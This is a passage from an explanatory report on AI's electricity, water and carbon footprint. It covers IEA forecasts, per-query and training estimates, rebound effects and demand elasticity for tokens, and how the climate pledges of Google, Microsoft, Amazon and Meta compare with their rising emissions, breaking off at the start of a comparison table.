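For example, a million servers that each draw 2 kilowatts when idle and 10 at most would use 68 TWh a year at 50% utilisation and a PUE of 1.3. At 70% utilisation they would use 87 TWh, so a modest error in one assumption can change the result by more than a quarter. The agency takes its utilisation rates and server lifetimes from American estimates and applies them worldwide.

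Company reports provide a partial check. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together used about 110 TWh in 2024, but the agency had to work out Amazon's electricity use from the company's water figures.

### How far the forecasts differ

The IEA's four scenarios range from 833 to 1,008 TWh in 2030, which is narrow for such a fast-changing industry. The agency attributes this to shortages that limit how quickly anyone can build. Buyers wait two to three years for a transformer and about five for a gas turbine, and memory makers can supply enough for at most about 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year through 2027. These constraints should ease later, and the range widens to between 942 and 1,637 TWh by 2035.

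Other forecasts vary more. For the United States, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite a range of 325 to 580 TWh as early as 2028 in *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors*. Epoch AI's Ostrovsky (2026) writes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that American AI data centres could demand 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade if current trends continue. At that level all year, they would use 876 TWh, more than twice the IEA's projection for all American data centres.

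Part of this gap may come from confusing capacity with consumption. The IEA also expects about 100 gigawatts of American data centre capacity in 2030, but assumes the average draw will be 49% of that. Operators install equipment gradually, keep spare capacity and rarely run everything at full power. Ostrovsky's figure still implies faster growth than the agency expects, because it covers only AI.

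Applications for grid connections are an even worse guide. In Texas, applications for large projects, most of them data centres, totalled 63 gigawatts by December 2024 and more than 230 by January 2026. The state's record peak demand is 85 gigawatts, and developers will never build many of these projects.

Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in another paper titled *Position*, report that forecasts of annual growth in electricity demand differ more than fourfold. They object that such forecasts are based on chip shipments rather than the work the chips do. These forecasts can be useful to a grid operator, but they can't show how much electricity a more efficient model would save.

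### How much of the total is AI?

The companies that know how large AI's footprint is don't publish the figure. In their 2024 environmental reports, Microsoft and Google attributed their rising electricity use mainly to AI but gave only totals for all their data centres, as w.media's *Measuring AI's power appetite 'bottom-up'* explains. Outsiders have therefore tried several indirect methods of estimating the footprint.

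The IEA measures electricity use by type of data centre. It expects AI-focused data centres to more than triple their consumption to 465 TWh by 2030, which implies that they used at most 155 TWh in 2025, or just under a third of the total for all data centres. On that basis, they accounted for up to three-quarters of the growth in data-centre consumption that year. These figures only approximate AI's own use, because AI-focused sites can also do other work and ordinary data centres run some AI.

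In *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, a United Nations University report, Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI used about 20% of data centre electricity in 2025 and project that its share will reach 40% by 2030. They put total data centre use in 2025 at 448 TWh, slightly below the IEA's figure, so AI would have used about 90 TWh.

Alex de Vries-Gao, who made an early estimate of about 3 Wh per ChatGPT query, calculates AI's power demand from the chip supply chain. In *Artificial intelligence*, De Vries-Gao (2025) describes the result as a starting point for studying an "otherwise opaque industry". His university, VU Amsterdam, gives his upper estimate for 2025 as around 23 gigawatts. If AI systems drew that much all year, they would use about 200 TWh, more than double the United Nations University's figure. AI could therefore account for between a fifth and two-fifths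 of the 2025 total.

### Small requests and large totals

Ordinary chat accounts for very little of this electricity. Spencer and Singh calculate that ten billion AI queries a day, roughly the number of web searches worldwide, would use just under 4 TWh a year at a generous 1 Wh each. Replacing every conventional search with a simple AI query would therefore use less than 1% as much electricity as data centres already do. ChatGPT handles an estimated 2.5 billion prompts a day. Aczel and colleagues calculate that these use 0.38 TWh a year at 0.42 Wh each, less than a thousandth of their estimate for all data centres.

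Kauf (2026) makes the same point in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, claiming that the electricity data centres use today could generate more text than all the world's adults could read in a year. The claim holds up at Epoch AI's estimate of 0.3 Wh for a 500-token answer. At that rate, 485 TWh would produce about 100 million words for each of some six billion adults. Reading 250 words a minute, they would need more than 18 hours a day to finish in a year.

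Some other uses need far more energy each time. If about 3.3 million people used coding agents as heavily as Hausfather, at 3,000 Wh a day, they would consume as much electricity as the IEA's ten billion queries. Aczel and colleagues estimate that a long, high-resolution AI video takes more than 415 Wh. At that rate, 66 million clips a day would use 10 TWh a year. There are no public figures for how many people use agents this heavily or how many of these videos are made.

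Training a single model also takes less energy than the totals might suggest. Aczel and colleagues cite estimates of 50 to 70 gigawatt-hours for GPT-4 and about 100 gigawatt-hours (0.1 TWh) for a model like GPT-5. At the GPT-5 figure, fifty training runs would use 5 TWh. But Ostrovsky points out that developers use many times as much computing power on experiments and abandoned models as on the final training run. At OpenAI and two Chinese developers, the final run took less than a quarter of the computing used for research and development. If energy use follows the same pattern, developing the fifty models would take more than 20 TWh.

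Much of the remaining electricity has little to do with generative AI. It powers the recommendation systems that choose posts, videos and advertisements for billions of people, as well as websites, email, payments, file storage and company databases. Businesses and institutions used 115 TWh in 2025 in data centres they run for themselves.

| Part of the 2025 total (categories overlap) | Electricity (TWh) | Basis |
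|---|---|---|
| All data centres | 448–485 | Two estimates that differ by 8% |
| Cooling and power supply | 133 | IEA model, with assumed PUEs |
| AI-focused data centres | up to 155 | Implied by the IEA's projection |
| All AI work | 90–200 | Outside estimates from different methods |
| ChatGPT text prompts | 0.4 | Estimated traffic and an assumed 0.42 Wh each |
| Training one leading model | 0.05–0.1 | Outside estimates |
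| Agents, video and recommendation systems | unknown | No worldwide usage data |

The total is fairly well known, but how it divides among uses is largely guesswork. Spencer and Singh infer that companies plan to use most of their planned capacity for something other than text chat. No company that has published a per-query figure has said how it will divide its future capacity among agents, video, training and other work. The agency's forecast of rapid growth therefore depends heavily on the uses for which it has the least data, such as agents.

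### Is the footprint large or small?

In *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment*, the blogger Andy Masley argues that people should stop feeling guilty about chatbots. He estimates that an average prompt causes less than 1/150,000 of an average American's daily emissions, even including training, hardware, cooling and idle chips, so a hundred prompts a day would add less than 0.07%. In *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT?*, the data scientist Hannah Ritchie also finds the personal footprint "very small", but she treats the total for all data centres as a separate question. Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy for developing the model. An American household would have to send more than 400 such messages a day to raise its electricity use by 1%.

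The United Nations University's numbers support this view of chatbots, since ChatGPT's text prompts are a small part of the university's total. Its comparisons make the prompts' footprint seem larger. Aczel and colleagues write that offsetting a year of those prompts would take enough trees to cover Manhattan, but the area per person is small when divided among hundreds of millions of users.

Masley's argument doesn't extend to heavy use of agents. Hausfather's agents use about a tenth as much electricity as an average American household, so AI is a noticeable part of personal electricity use for someone like him. A small footprint per person also doesn't mean the total will stay small. Masley accepts this in *Reactions to MIT Technology Review's report on AI and the environment*, where he writes that AI is "bad for local environments" and that "future AI will be a problem".

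Some local effects are already large. According to the IEA's *Understanding the energy-AI nexus*, data centres used about 20% of Ireland's metered electricity and 25% of Virginia's, and more than 10% in five other American states. Ostrovsky reports that levels of nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, rose sharply near an xAI data centre in Memphis after the company installed gas turbines.

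The evidence on whether data centres raise electricity prices is mixed. Virginia, Oregon and Iowa have many data centres, yet their prices often rose less than the national average between 2020 and 2025, perhaps because more customers shared the fixed costs of the grid. More recently, wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest rose 76%, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of that rise to data centres. Some analysts instead blame the regional grid operator's faulty forecasts.

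Water and land use are harder to judge. Aczel and colleagues estimate that generating electricity for data centres consumed 4.5 trillion litres of water in 2025 and occupied 6,900 square kilometres, more than four times the area of Greater London. They expect both to roughly double by 2030. They warn that low-carbon power doesn't necessarily use little water or land, so a company could cut its emissions by moving to a region where generating its electricity uses more of a scarce water supply.

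Their water figure works out to about 10 litres per kWh, nearly nine times what Google's data centres evaporate on site for each kWh of computing. A figure this high probably includes a lot of evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs, and it would apply equally to electricity for trains or refrigerators. It also excludes cooling water at the data centres, which is often what nearby towns worry about.

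The Independent reports that De Vries-Gao puts AI's water use in 2025 at 312 to 767 billion litres, possibly more than all the bottled water people drink in a year. Bottled water is a tiny part of human water use, so this comparison makes AI's use look large. The United Nations University's method would give a higher figure, about 900 billion litres even without counting water used for cooling, if AI used 20% of data centre electricity. De Vries-Gao calls water "even more difficult to assess" than carbon. His paper, *The carbon and water footprints of data centers*, explains that company reports don't separate AI from other computing and often don't give enough information to calculate even the data centre total.

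The carbon forecasts conflict more directly. Aczel and colleagues expect data centres to emit 399 million tonnes in 2030, more than the IEA expects even in 2035, when data centres will use more electricity. They assume that each kWh emits 422 grams in both 2025 and 2030, whereas the IEA assumes that grids will become cleaner. The IEA's assumption seems more realistic for the world as a whole, but it could be too optimistic if developers rely heavily on new gas plants.

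Aczel and colleagues also disagree with Masley about what people should do. They want users to choose the lightest model that can do a job and to avoid images and video when text is enough. Masley thinks the climate movement should spend its limited time on power plants, driving and meat. Masley is right about people who ask a chatbot a few questions a day. Aczel and colleagues' advice makes more sense for a company that chooses the default model for millions of customers, or for anyone who leaves agents running all day.

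### Will AI save more energy than it uses?

AI can also reduce energy use elsewhere, for example by adjusting the heating in an office or helping a steelworks run its furnaces. Spencer and Singh estimate that existing applications could save 13.5 exajoules (3,750 TWh) a year by 2035 if firms adopted them widely. This is about 3% of the energy that the world's homes, vehicles and businesses use. Data centres would use 1,193 TWh in that year, so the potential saving is about three times as large.

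The agency's estimate describes what is possible and is not a forecast. The agency extrapolated from individual case studies to whole industries, and successful projects may not be typical. Firms would also need digital equipment, good data and skilled staff, and a shortage of digital skills was the most common obstacle in the agency's survey of energy companies. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that the energy sector is still struggling to adopt AI tools while energy demand from AI-focused data centres grows rapidly.

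Even if the savings materialise, they do little to justify the growth in data centres, because society could have most of the savings without most of that growth. Many commercial energy-saving tools use older forms of machine learning or small models trained for one job, which typically need many orders of magnitude less energy than the large models behind chatbots and agents. Large models may still help indirectly by speeding up research into batteries or other technologies, but the agency's estimate of 13.5 exajoules covers only applications that already exist.

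AI could also increase energy use by speeding up economic growth. The IEA puts this effect at 6 to 19 exajoules in 2035, compared with about 4.3 for data centres. If these estimates are right, firms would have to achieve about a third of the potential savings to offset data centres alone, and about three-quarters to offset the low estimate of the growth effect as well. At the high estimate, even the full savings would not be enough. The agency warns against adding up estimates of such different reliability, and it leaves both the savings and the growth effect out of its main energy scenarios.

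The study by He and colleagues looks at what happens when American workplaces adopt AI fully. It finds a saving of about 64 TWh a year in commercial buildings, but increases of about 366 TWh in industry and 328 TWh in transport. The net increase is about 630 TWh, with a range of roughly 150 to 1,200, compared with 176 TWh for American data centres in 2023. For the energy that AI affects, the calculation is:

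Change in energy = (1 − efficiency gain) × (1 + growth in activity) − 1

If AI cuts the energy per delivery by 20%, for instance, total energy falls only if deliveries grow by less than 25%. At the midpoints of the ranges that He and colleagues assume for transport, efficiency improves by about 20% and activity grows by about 70%, so energy use rises. The result depends on the growth figure, which the researchers took from studies of other technologies because no estimates for AI exist in these sectors. A more cautious method halves their net increase. Their work shows that large savings are far from certain, but it is weak evidence that AI will raise energy use by any particular amount.

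Technology companies sometimes publish their own estimates of the emissions their AI products have helped customers avoid. Like claims about clean power contracts, these estimates depend on a guess about what would have happened otherwise. If a delivery firm's vans use 20% less fuel after it adopts AI route planning, but ordinary software would have saved 15%, AI deserves credit for only five percentage points. A seller that compares its product with no software at all can claim all 20. The delivery firm and the van manufacturer may also claim the same saving.

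Independent measurements that compared similar customers with and without the product would be more convincing. Some of the published evidence is much weaker. One of the IEA's examples is AI software that monitors more than 10,000 transformers in the United States. The example relies on an undated page from the company that sells the software, and the benefit it describes is fewer power cuts, not lower energy use. Avoided emissions also fall outside scopes 1, 2 and 3, so a company can't subtract them from the emissions of its own data centres, however good the estimate.

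## Does using less energy per task reduce total consumption?

AI tasks take far less energy than they used to, yet data centres use more electricity every year. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, while consumption at AI-focused data centres rose by half in 2025. The efficiency gains may have kept consumption from growing even faster, or they may have caused some of the growth by making AI cheaper and so encouraging people to use it more.

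Economists call this second possibility the rebound effect. Santetti (2025), in *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles*, defines it as the share of an expected saving that never materialises:

Rebound = (1 − actual reduction in energy use ÷ expected reduction) × 100%

If engineers expect a change to save 10 gigawatt-hours and it saves 6, the rebound is 40%. If the rebound exceeds 100%, the change increases consumption, which economists call backfire. The saving is measured against what consumption would have been without the change, which nobody can observe. Total consumption can therefore rise from one year to the next even if it is lower than it would have been without the change.

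In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines made coal power cheaper, so more industries adopted it and coal consumption rose. *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024) quotes him as calling it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to equate economical use of fuel with lower consumption: "The very contrary is the truth." Many writers now call this kind of backfire the Jevons paradox.

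### The condition for backfire

Whether a saving backfires depends on the price elasticity of demand, η, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Suppose that η is the same at every price, and that the price of a task is proportional to the energy it takes. With k and A as constants:

Price = k × energy per task

Number of tasks = A × price^(−η)

Multiplying the number of tasks by the energy per task gives:

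Total energy ∝ (energy per task)^(1 − η)

If the energy per task falls to a tenth, the results are:

| Elasticity (η) | Number of tasks | Total energy, compared with before | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 10% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | 32% | 24% |
| 1 | 10 times as many | 100% | 100% |
| 1.3 | 20 times as many | 200% | 211% |

An elasticity of 1 describes a buyer with a fixed budget. A firm that always spends $1,000 a month on AI buys ten times as many tasks when the price falls to a tenth, and its energy use stays the same. As Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a fall in cost raises total consumption only if it increases total spending.

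### Saving electricity and saving chip time

In practice, the price of an answer does not closely follow its energy use, because electricity is a small part of the cost. Demirer and colleagues found that buyers on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to hundreds of models, paid on average about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens in 2025. For his coding agents, Hausfather used factors of 0.32 kWh per million input tokens and 0.96 kWh per million output tokens. At an assumed 10 cents per kWh, electricity accounts for about 3% of the input price and 2% to 5% of the output price. These shares are rough because Hausfather's factors describe Google's models, while the prices cover many companies' models.

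When electricity is a small share of a task's price, saving electricity alone hardly changes that price. If electricity is 5% of the price and its use per task falls tenfold, the price falls by 4.5%. Even at a price elasticity of demand of 1.3, people would run about 6% more tasks, and total energy use would fall by 89%. At the same 5% share, a small electricity saving would increase total energy use only if the elasticity exceeded 20.

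Most efficiency methods companies use, such as batching and caching, also save chip time, which costs much more than the electricity. Suppose chips and electricity together make up 60% of the price, and a new method cuts the use of both tenfold. The price then falls by 54%. At an elasticity of 1.3, people would run 2.7 times as many tasks and total energy use would fall by 73%, a much smaller saving than before. Energy use would double, as in the table, only if the rest of the price, including staff, training and profit, also fell tenfold per task.

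Measures that save electricity but not chip time, such as lowering a chip's clock speed, should therefore cause the smallest rebound in consumption, but companies also have the least commercial reason to adopt them.

Sellers do not always pass efficiency savings on to customers. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked models on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. List prices changed in only 3.5% of the weeks in which a model was on sale, and price changes for heavily used models were as likely to be increases as cuts. The price of a given level of ability still fell by 71% a year, because new models offered more for the money. A company that makes an existing model cheaper to run may therefore keep the saving as profit until it launches the next one.

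Both competition and technology affect prices. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that price cuts began to accelerate in May 2024 and attributes this mainly to competition, after the Chinese company DeepSeek started a price war and OpenAI launched GPT-4o mini. The statistical test shows that the trend changed around then, but not why. The paper also estimates that the output the best providers could get from the same inputs rose about fourfold during 2024, so technology was still cutting costs.

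Many people pay nothing for an additional request because they use a free chatbot or have a flat subscription. They respond to speed and usage limits instead. Demirer and colleagues found that, among sellers of the same model, a 1% shorter wait for the first token was associated with about 0.13% more use. Caching shortens that wait, so it could encourage use even if nobody's bill changes.

### When chips and power are scarce

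The calculations so far assume that companies can meet all demand at the going price, but since 2022 they have often been unable to. Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, describes the market as short of capacity throughout that period. Tunguz, in *There's not enough AI*, quotes the chief executives of Alphabet and Amazon on their results for the second quarter of 2026. Sundar Pichai said that Alphabet continued "to be supply constrained", and Andy Jassy expected Amazon to lack capacity through 2027.

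When demand for computing exceeds supply, a data centre runs all the chips it can power, so more efficient software raises its output without reducing its electricity use. The rebound is then about 100%, whatever the elasticity of demand, until supply catches up. This applies even to better cooling, since a company can use the power it saves to run more chips.

Elasticity also affects how much investors choose to build next. If efficiency gains doubled every data centre's output, the price would have to fall to sell the extra tokens. At an elasticity of 0.5, it would fall to a quarter of its previous level and the industry's revenue per megawatt would halve, which would discourage new construction. At 1.3, the price would fall by 41% and revenue per megawatt would rise by 17%, which would encourage it. A single company has a reason to expand either way, because doubling its own output barely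 affects the market price.

### The flat years from 2010 to 2018

Data centres have already had one period when computing grew rapidly but energy use rose only slightly. Between 2010 and 2018, their worldwide consumption rose 6%, from 194 TWh to 205 TWh, while computing output, measured in compute instances (virtual machines that share physical servers), rose to 6.5 times its earlier level. Storage capacity grew 26-fold and data traffic 11-fold. Masanet and colleagues published these results in *Science* in February 2020, and Koomey, one of the team, summarises them in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (2020).

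Energy use per instance fell by about 20% a year. Servers became four times as energy-efficient, and operators needed a fifth as many for each workload. Average PUE fell by 25%, and storage drives came to use just over a tenth of the energy per terabyte. Hölzle (2020), writing for Google in *Data centers are more energy efficient than ever*, said the study had "validated our efforts".

The study is the best historical evidence that efficiency can limit total consumption, but it doesn't rule out a large rebound. Energy per instance fell by 84% over the eight years. If demand would have stayed at its 2010 level without the efficiency gains, those gains should have cut total consumption by 84%, and the rebound was about 107%. If demand would have risen 6.5-fold anyway, as people took up smartphones and streaming video, there was no rebound, and efficiency prevented more than 1,000 TWh of consumption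 in 2018 alone. The actual rebound was probably between these two figures, but it can't be calculated from the totals.

Some of that period's savings are also hard to repeat. Operators that have already filled their half-empty servers can't make that saving again, and the best data centres now have a PUE below 1.1, which leaves little overhead to cut. The number of physical servers grew by only 30% over the eight years, whereas AI companies have been adding chips very quickly. The Chancery Lane Project's *Beyond legal artificial intelligence and energy usage revisited* cites a figure of 3.7 million GPUs shipped by NVIDIA in 2024, over a million more than in 2023.

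The flat period ended before the chatbot boom. In *The environmental impact of ICT*, Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre (2026) use IEA data to date the change to 2017, when consumption began to grow by about 12% a year, fastest in the United States. They attribute the growth to cloud computing, online media and social networks as well as AI. In 2020, Koomey and his co-authors thought existing technology could handle one more doubling of demand with roughly constant energy use if industry and governments kept pushing for efficiency. The IEA's 2024 estimate of 416 TWh is twice their figure for 2018, though the two come from different models.

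Koomey and Masanet point out in *Understanding AI Energy Use* that data centre electricity use roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005, which prompted the industry to take efficiency seriously, and growth then slowed. They see a similar pattern in AI, where companies at first bought any chips they could get and turned to efficiency when shortages held them back. If the comparison is right, another plateau could follow, but they say it is unclear how far efficiency will offset growing demand this time.

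### Arguments that efficiency will not be enough

Patterson and colleagues predicted in 2022 that the carbon footprint of machine learning training would "plateau, then shrink". Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, reply that a more efficient model does not imply lower total consumption and that the opposite is "highly plausible". They see no reason to assume that AI will follow the path of earlier technologies, though they accept that alarming forecasts from the dot-com boom proved wrong. They also join Koomey and Masanet in asking companies for better data.

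Rebound can be direct or indirect. Direct rebound is extra use of the service that became more efficient, such as more chatbot requests because each one costs less. Indirect rebound is extra consumption elsewhere in the economy. For example, cheaper AI may lead software companies to add AI features to their products, which may lead customers to replace phones and laptops that still work. A data centre's electricity meter would not record the energy used to make the new devices.

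Luccioni and colleagues also discuss AI that makes other industries more productive. They cite an estimate by Microsoft employees that one deal to help ExxonMobil produce more oil could add far more carbon than Microsoft planned to remove that year. If the estimate is right, this harm comes from what AI can do. It would be much the same if the model used ten times as much electricity, so we can learn little from it about whether efficient models are worth having.

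Nobody has measured indirect rebound for AI. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) treats rebound as one way AI could amplify environmental damage, but it is based on a literature review and six interviews and describes its quantification as uncertain.

Santetti reviews estimates of the rebound effect, the share of expected energy savings lost to increased consumption, for the whole American economy. They range from 13% to 104%, depending on the method. His own estimates are close to 100% within about three years. He treats any drop in energy use that economic activity and energy prices don't explain as an efficiency gain, then measures how long it lasts. But a mild winter could also cause such a drop, which would fade without any rebound, so his method may overestimate the effect. These estimates are also a poor guide to AI because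 they average across uses such as cars, factories and heating.

*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) argues that reasoning models lack the limits that eventually made demand for earlier digital services level off. People can watch only so many hours of video, and developers of earlier language models ran short of good text to train them on. Reasoning models keep improving with more computation, both in training and when they answer, so developers can use any saving for longer reasoning. Wiesner and colleagues would expect companies to use up the gains this way even if hardware became ten times more efficient and software a thousand times.

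They also argue that efficiency gains are running out, because chips are approaching physical limits and the best data centres have little overhead left to cut. This part of their case is weaker. Koomey and Masanet write that current technology is far from the physical limits of computing, and the IEA's estimate that efficiency per task improves tenfold each year does not suggest a slowdown.

The claim that demand has no saturation point is more plausible, but it may not hold for every task. More computation may keep improving a model long after users stop finding the improvement worth paying for. On OpenRouter, Demirer and colleagues found that most tokens came from models well below the best available, and that people used much less capable models for translation than for programming. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model typically lost half its share of programming work within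 nine weeks as better ones appeared, but lost no share in translation. Demand for better translation may therefore be close to saturated, while programmers still want more capable models. Programming accounts for half of the tokens that OpenRouter classifies by use.

If companies reinvested every saving, their energy use would stay constant, as with the fixed budget of $1,000. Energy use would grow only if they increased their budgets, which they have done. The IEA puts capital spending by the largest technology companies at more than $400 billion in 2025 and expects it to rise by another 75% in 2026. Efficiency may have encouraged some of this spending, but so have competition and the hope of future profits.

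### Measured demand for tokens

Economists have begun to estimate the elasticity of demand for AI directly. Demirer and colleagues compared companies selling the same open model, often at different prices. Across 32,539 daily observations, each covering one seller and one model, a 1% lower price was associated with 1.11% more tokens. The comparison holds the model constant, so differences in quality between models cannot distort it. The standard error is 0.22, so the true figure could plausibly be between about 0.7 and 1.5.

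This number overstates how much lower prices increase total token use, and therefore energy use. When one seller cuts its price, many of its new customers come from other sellers, and OpenRouter's software automatically sends some requests to cheaper sellers. Neither adds to the total number of tokens. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the market-wide elasticity is substantially smaller and that backfire is unlikely in the short run.

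Zhang and colleagues compared different models with one another and found a price elasticity of about 0.7 for the typical model. This figure includes customers who merely switch between models. But expensive models may have advantages that the researchers couldn't measure, which would make buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. To solve this problem, the researchers looked for price changes unrelated to quality, but they found none they could use. Ability had a much larger effect than price. An improvement of one standard deviation on their ability scale multiplied a model's share of use about fifteenfold.

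*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, also finds that demand responds weakly to price overall. It reports some evidence of a Jevons paradox for very cheap, fast models, which people used for many more tasks. But this evidence is correlational, and these models may have become popular for reasons other than price.

If price followed energy use exactly, a tenfold efficiency gain would halve total energy use at an elasticity of 0.7 and raise it by 29% at 1.11. But both estimates include switching between models, and price follows energy use only loosely, so cheaper tokens alone seem unlikely to raise total energy use over a few months. That conclusion applies to software developers who can easily change models, because OpenRouter's data leave out ChatGPT's users and large companies with negotiated contracts.

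Demand could respond much more strongly over several years. A company may need a year to redesign its work around AI, and a lower price may lead someone to invent a product that nobody could have sold before. Demirer and colleagues leave open the possibility of backfire over this longer period, but no study has measured it.

### What rising totals can and cannot show

Without long-run estimates, many writers point to total consumption. Jegham and colleagues, for example, observe that AI use is growing much faster than efficiency and describe this as "aligned with the Jevons Paradox". Koomey and Masanet reply that demand is growing because the technology is new, and would outpace efficiency anyway.

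Total spending doesn't show whether backfire is occurring either. The IEA reports that the revenue of major AI developers rose fivefold in a year, while the number of active users tripled. The price of a given ability was falling, but a lower price and higher spending indicate backfire only if nothing else has changed. If models can also do new things, people will buy more at every price, and spending can rise even when the elasticity is well below 1.

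Falling prices can hardly be the main cause of OpenRouter's growth, even allowing for the part that came from developers who discovered it or moved to it from elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues report that its weekly volume rose from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, almost 14,000 times as many. At a decline of 71% a year, the price of a given ability fell about 27-fold over that period. For price to explain all the growth, the elasticity would have to be about 2.9, far above any of the estimates. The average price that buyers paid fell by only 17% a year, because they moved to better models, and on that measure the elasticity would have to be about 19.

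New abilities probably explain more. Evans attributes the capacity shortage in the first half of 2026 almost entirely to software development, where AI had suddenly become good enough for people to want a great deal of it. Yet individual model launches seem to matter little by themselves. Demirer and colleagues found that only one major release in 2025 caused an unusual jump in OpenRouter's total tokens.

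However, ability and efficiency are hard to separate, because some new uses are practical only at low prices. Hausfather's coding agents processed 3.2 billion tokens in eight weeks. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports that OpenAI charged $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 in 2020. At that price, Hausfather's usage would have cost at least $192,000. At $1 per million, it would cost $3,200, before any discount for cached text. Coding agents needed better models, but few people would run them at 2020 prices. This growth therefore needed efficiency gains, even if they were not enough to cause it, and Koomey and Masanet's reply does not address this.

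An experiment could narrow the disagreement by offering randomly chosen customers a lower price or a higher usage limit for an unchanged model, then recording their total use of AI from all suppliers for at least a year. Researchers could also study a sudden industry-wide price cut. Zhang and colleagues found that other companies' list prices barely moved after DeepSeek released its cheap models in January 2025, so that release did not provide such a cut.

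Companies could also publish how much energy goes to each kind of task. If energy per task fell tenfold across all AI work in 2025 and total consumption rose by half, the industry must have done about 15 times as much work. If the number of users also tripled, the work done per user would have grown about fivefold. If those users were asking more of the same short questions after prices fell, rebound would be a likely explanation. If they had moved to agents and video as soon as these worked well, new abilities would be a more likely explanation. Researchers would also need to know how many requests companies turned away or delayed for lack of capacity, because demand can grow even when use does not.

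### Caps and carbon prices

Wiesner and colleagues propose limiting rebound with caps on resource use and taxes on environmental damage. If a government capped the country's data centres at 100 TWh a year, they could not use more than that however cheap AI became, and greater efficiency would let them do more work within the cap. The cap would have to cover a large enough area, or companies would build elsewhere. A cap on electricity would also treat wind and coal power alike, while a cap on emissions would give companies a reason to choose wind.

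A carbon price would make polluting electricity more expensive without capping the total. At $100 per tonne and the American average of 341 grams per kWh, it would add 3.4 cents to each kilowatt-hour. That is about a third of the 10-cent electricity price assumed above, enough to influence where a company builds and what power it buys. But it would add only about 3 cents to the price of a million output tokens, which sell for $2 to $4. At a price elasticity of 1, people would use roughly 1% fewer tokens.

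Cancelling rebound would require a far higher tax. If an efficiency gain cut the price of a task from 10 cents to 1 cent, it would take a 9-cent tax to keep demand where it was. In one model of Austrian households that Santetti cites, a 10% gain in the efficiency of fossil fuel use led to a 65% rebound, and neutralising it required a 43% tax on fossil fuels.

Governments could also tax tokens directly. *Position*, a paper on this idea, considers the objection that such a tax would reduce the extra demand that efficiency creates. The proposal aims to protect jobs and reduce inequality, so its supporters see that effect as a drawback and suggest delaying the tax until AI has transformed economic growth. Reducing that demand could benefit the climate, but a token tax would target emissions poorly, because it would charge the same for a token from a small model on solar power as for one from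 a large model on coal power.

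## What did the largest AI companies promise, and what have they reported since?

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all voluntarily set climate goals in 2019 or 2020, before the boom in generative AI. Their emissions have risen substantially since then, including by between 16% and 45% in their latest reporting years. Whether a company is breaking its promise depends on what it promised to limit.

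### What the promises limit

| What the promise limits | Example | What can still grow |
|---|---|---|
| Total emissions | Google: half the 2019 level by 2030 | Electricity use, if clean power contracts cover it |
| Emissions per unit | Amazon: 65% less carbon per unit of electricity by 2030 than in 2019 | Electricity use and total emissions |
| Share of clean electricity | Meta: clean power equal to 100% of its annual use | Electricity use, and emissions on the local grid |
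| Data centre overhead | A maximum PUE | Electricity for computing |
| Water | Google: replenish 120% of the fresh water it consumes | Water consumption |

Google, Amazon and Meta promise to reach "net zero", which means cutting emissions and cancelling out the rest, for example by paying others to remove carbon dioxide from the air. Microsoft promises to be "carbon negative", removing more than it emits. Both promises limit net emissions, so a company's success depends partly on how many removal credits it buys and whether the projects behind them work.

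None of the four companies lists a maximum PUE among its main climate goals, though they report their PUE. Amazon's average was 1.14 in 2025. Eliminating all overhead would cut the electricity use of Amazon's data centres by only 12%, and Google's electricity use grew by three times that percentage in a single year.

A company can meet an intensity target, which limits emissions per unit of output, while its total emissions rise. Suppose a company uses 10 TWh of electricity a year, emits 400 grams per kWh, or 4 million tonnes in total, and promises to halve its emissions per kWh. If it later uses 40 TWh a year at 200 grams per kWh, it has kept its promise, but its emissions have doubled to 8 million tonnes.

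Amazon reports that its emissions per dollar of revenue fell by 38% between 2019 and 2025, from 182 to 113 grams. Its total emissions still rose by 58%, because revenue grew to 2.56 times its 2019 level. The company describes this as "decoupling growth from emissions", which is true in the sense that emissions grew more slowly than sales, but the effect on the climate depends on total emissions.

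None of the four companies has published a goal that caps its electricity use. The targets in Meta's *Connecting to a better reality*, for example, cover emissions, clean power, suppliers and water. Meta's plans would increase its electricity use. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in January 2026 that the company intended to build "tens of gigawatts this decade" and hundreds or more over time, according to Fortune (2026). Ten gigawatts running all year would use 88 TWh, about three and a half times as much electricity as Meta used in 2025.

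An emissions target could indirectly cap electricity use if it calculated emissions from the local grid's average mix. All four companies instead measure their progress with market-based figures, which leave out electricity covered by clean power contracts, so a company can use more electricity without reporting higher emissions if it signs more contracts.

### The four reports side by side

The table below shows the latest results, with emissions in millions of tonnes of CO2 equivalent. Most of the numbers come from Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* on Google's parent company, Alphabet, from Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) and from Amazon's sustainability report. *Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset* (Clancy, 2026) gives the main figures from Meta's sustainability report.

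| | Google | Microsoft | Amazon | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting year | 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 | 2025 | 2025 |
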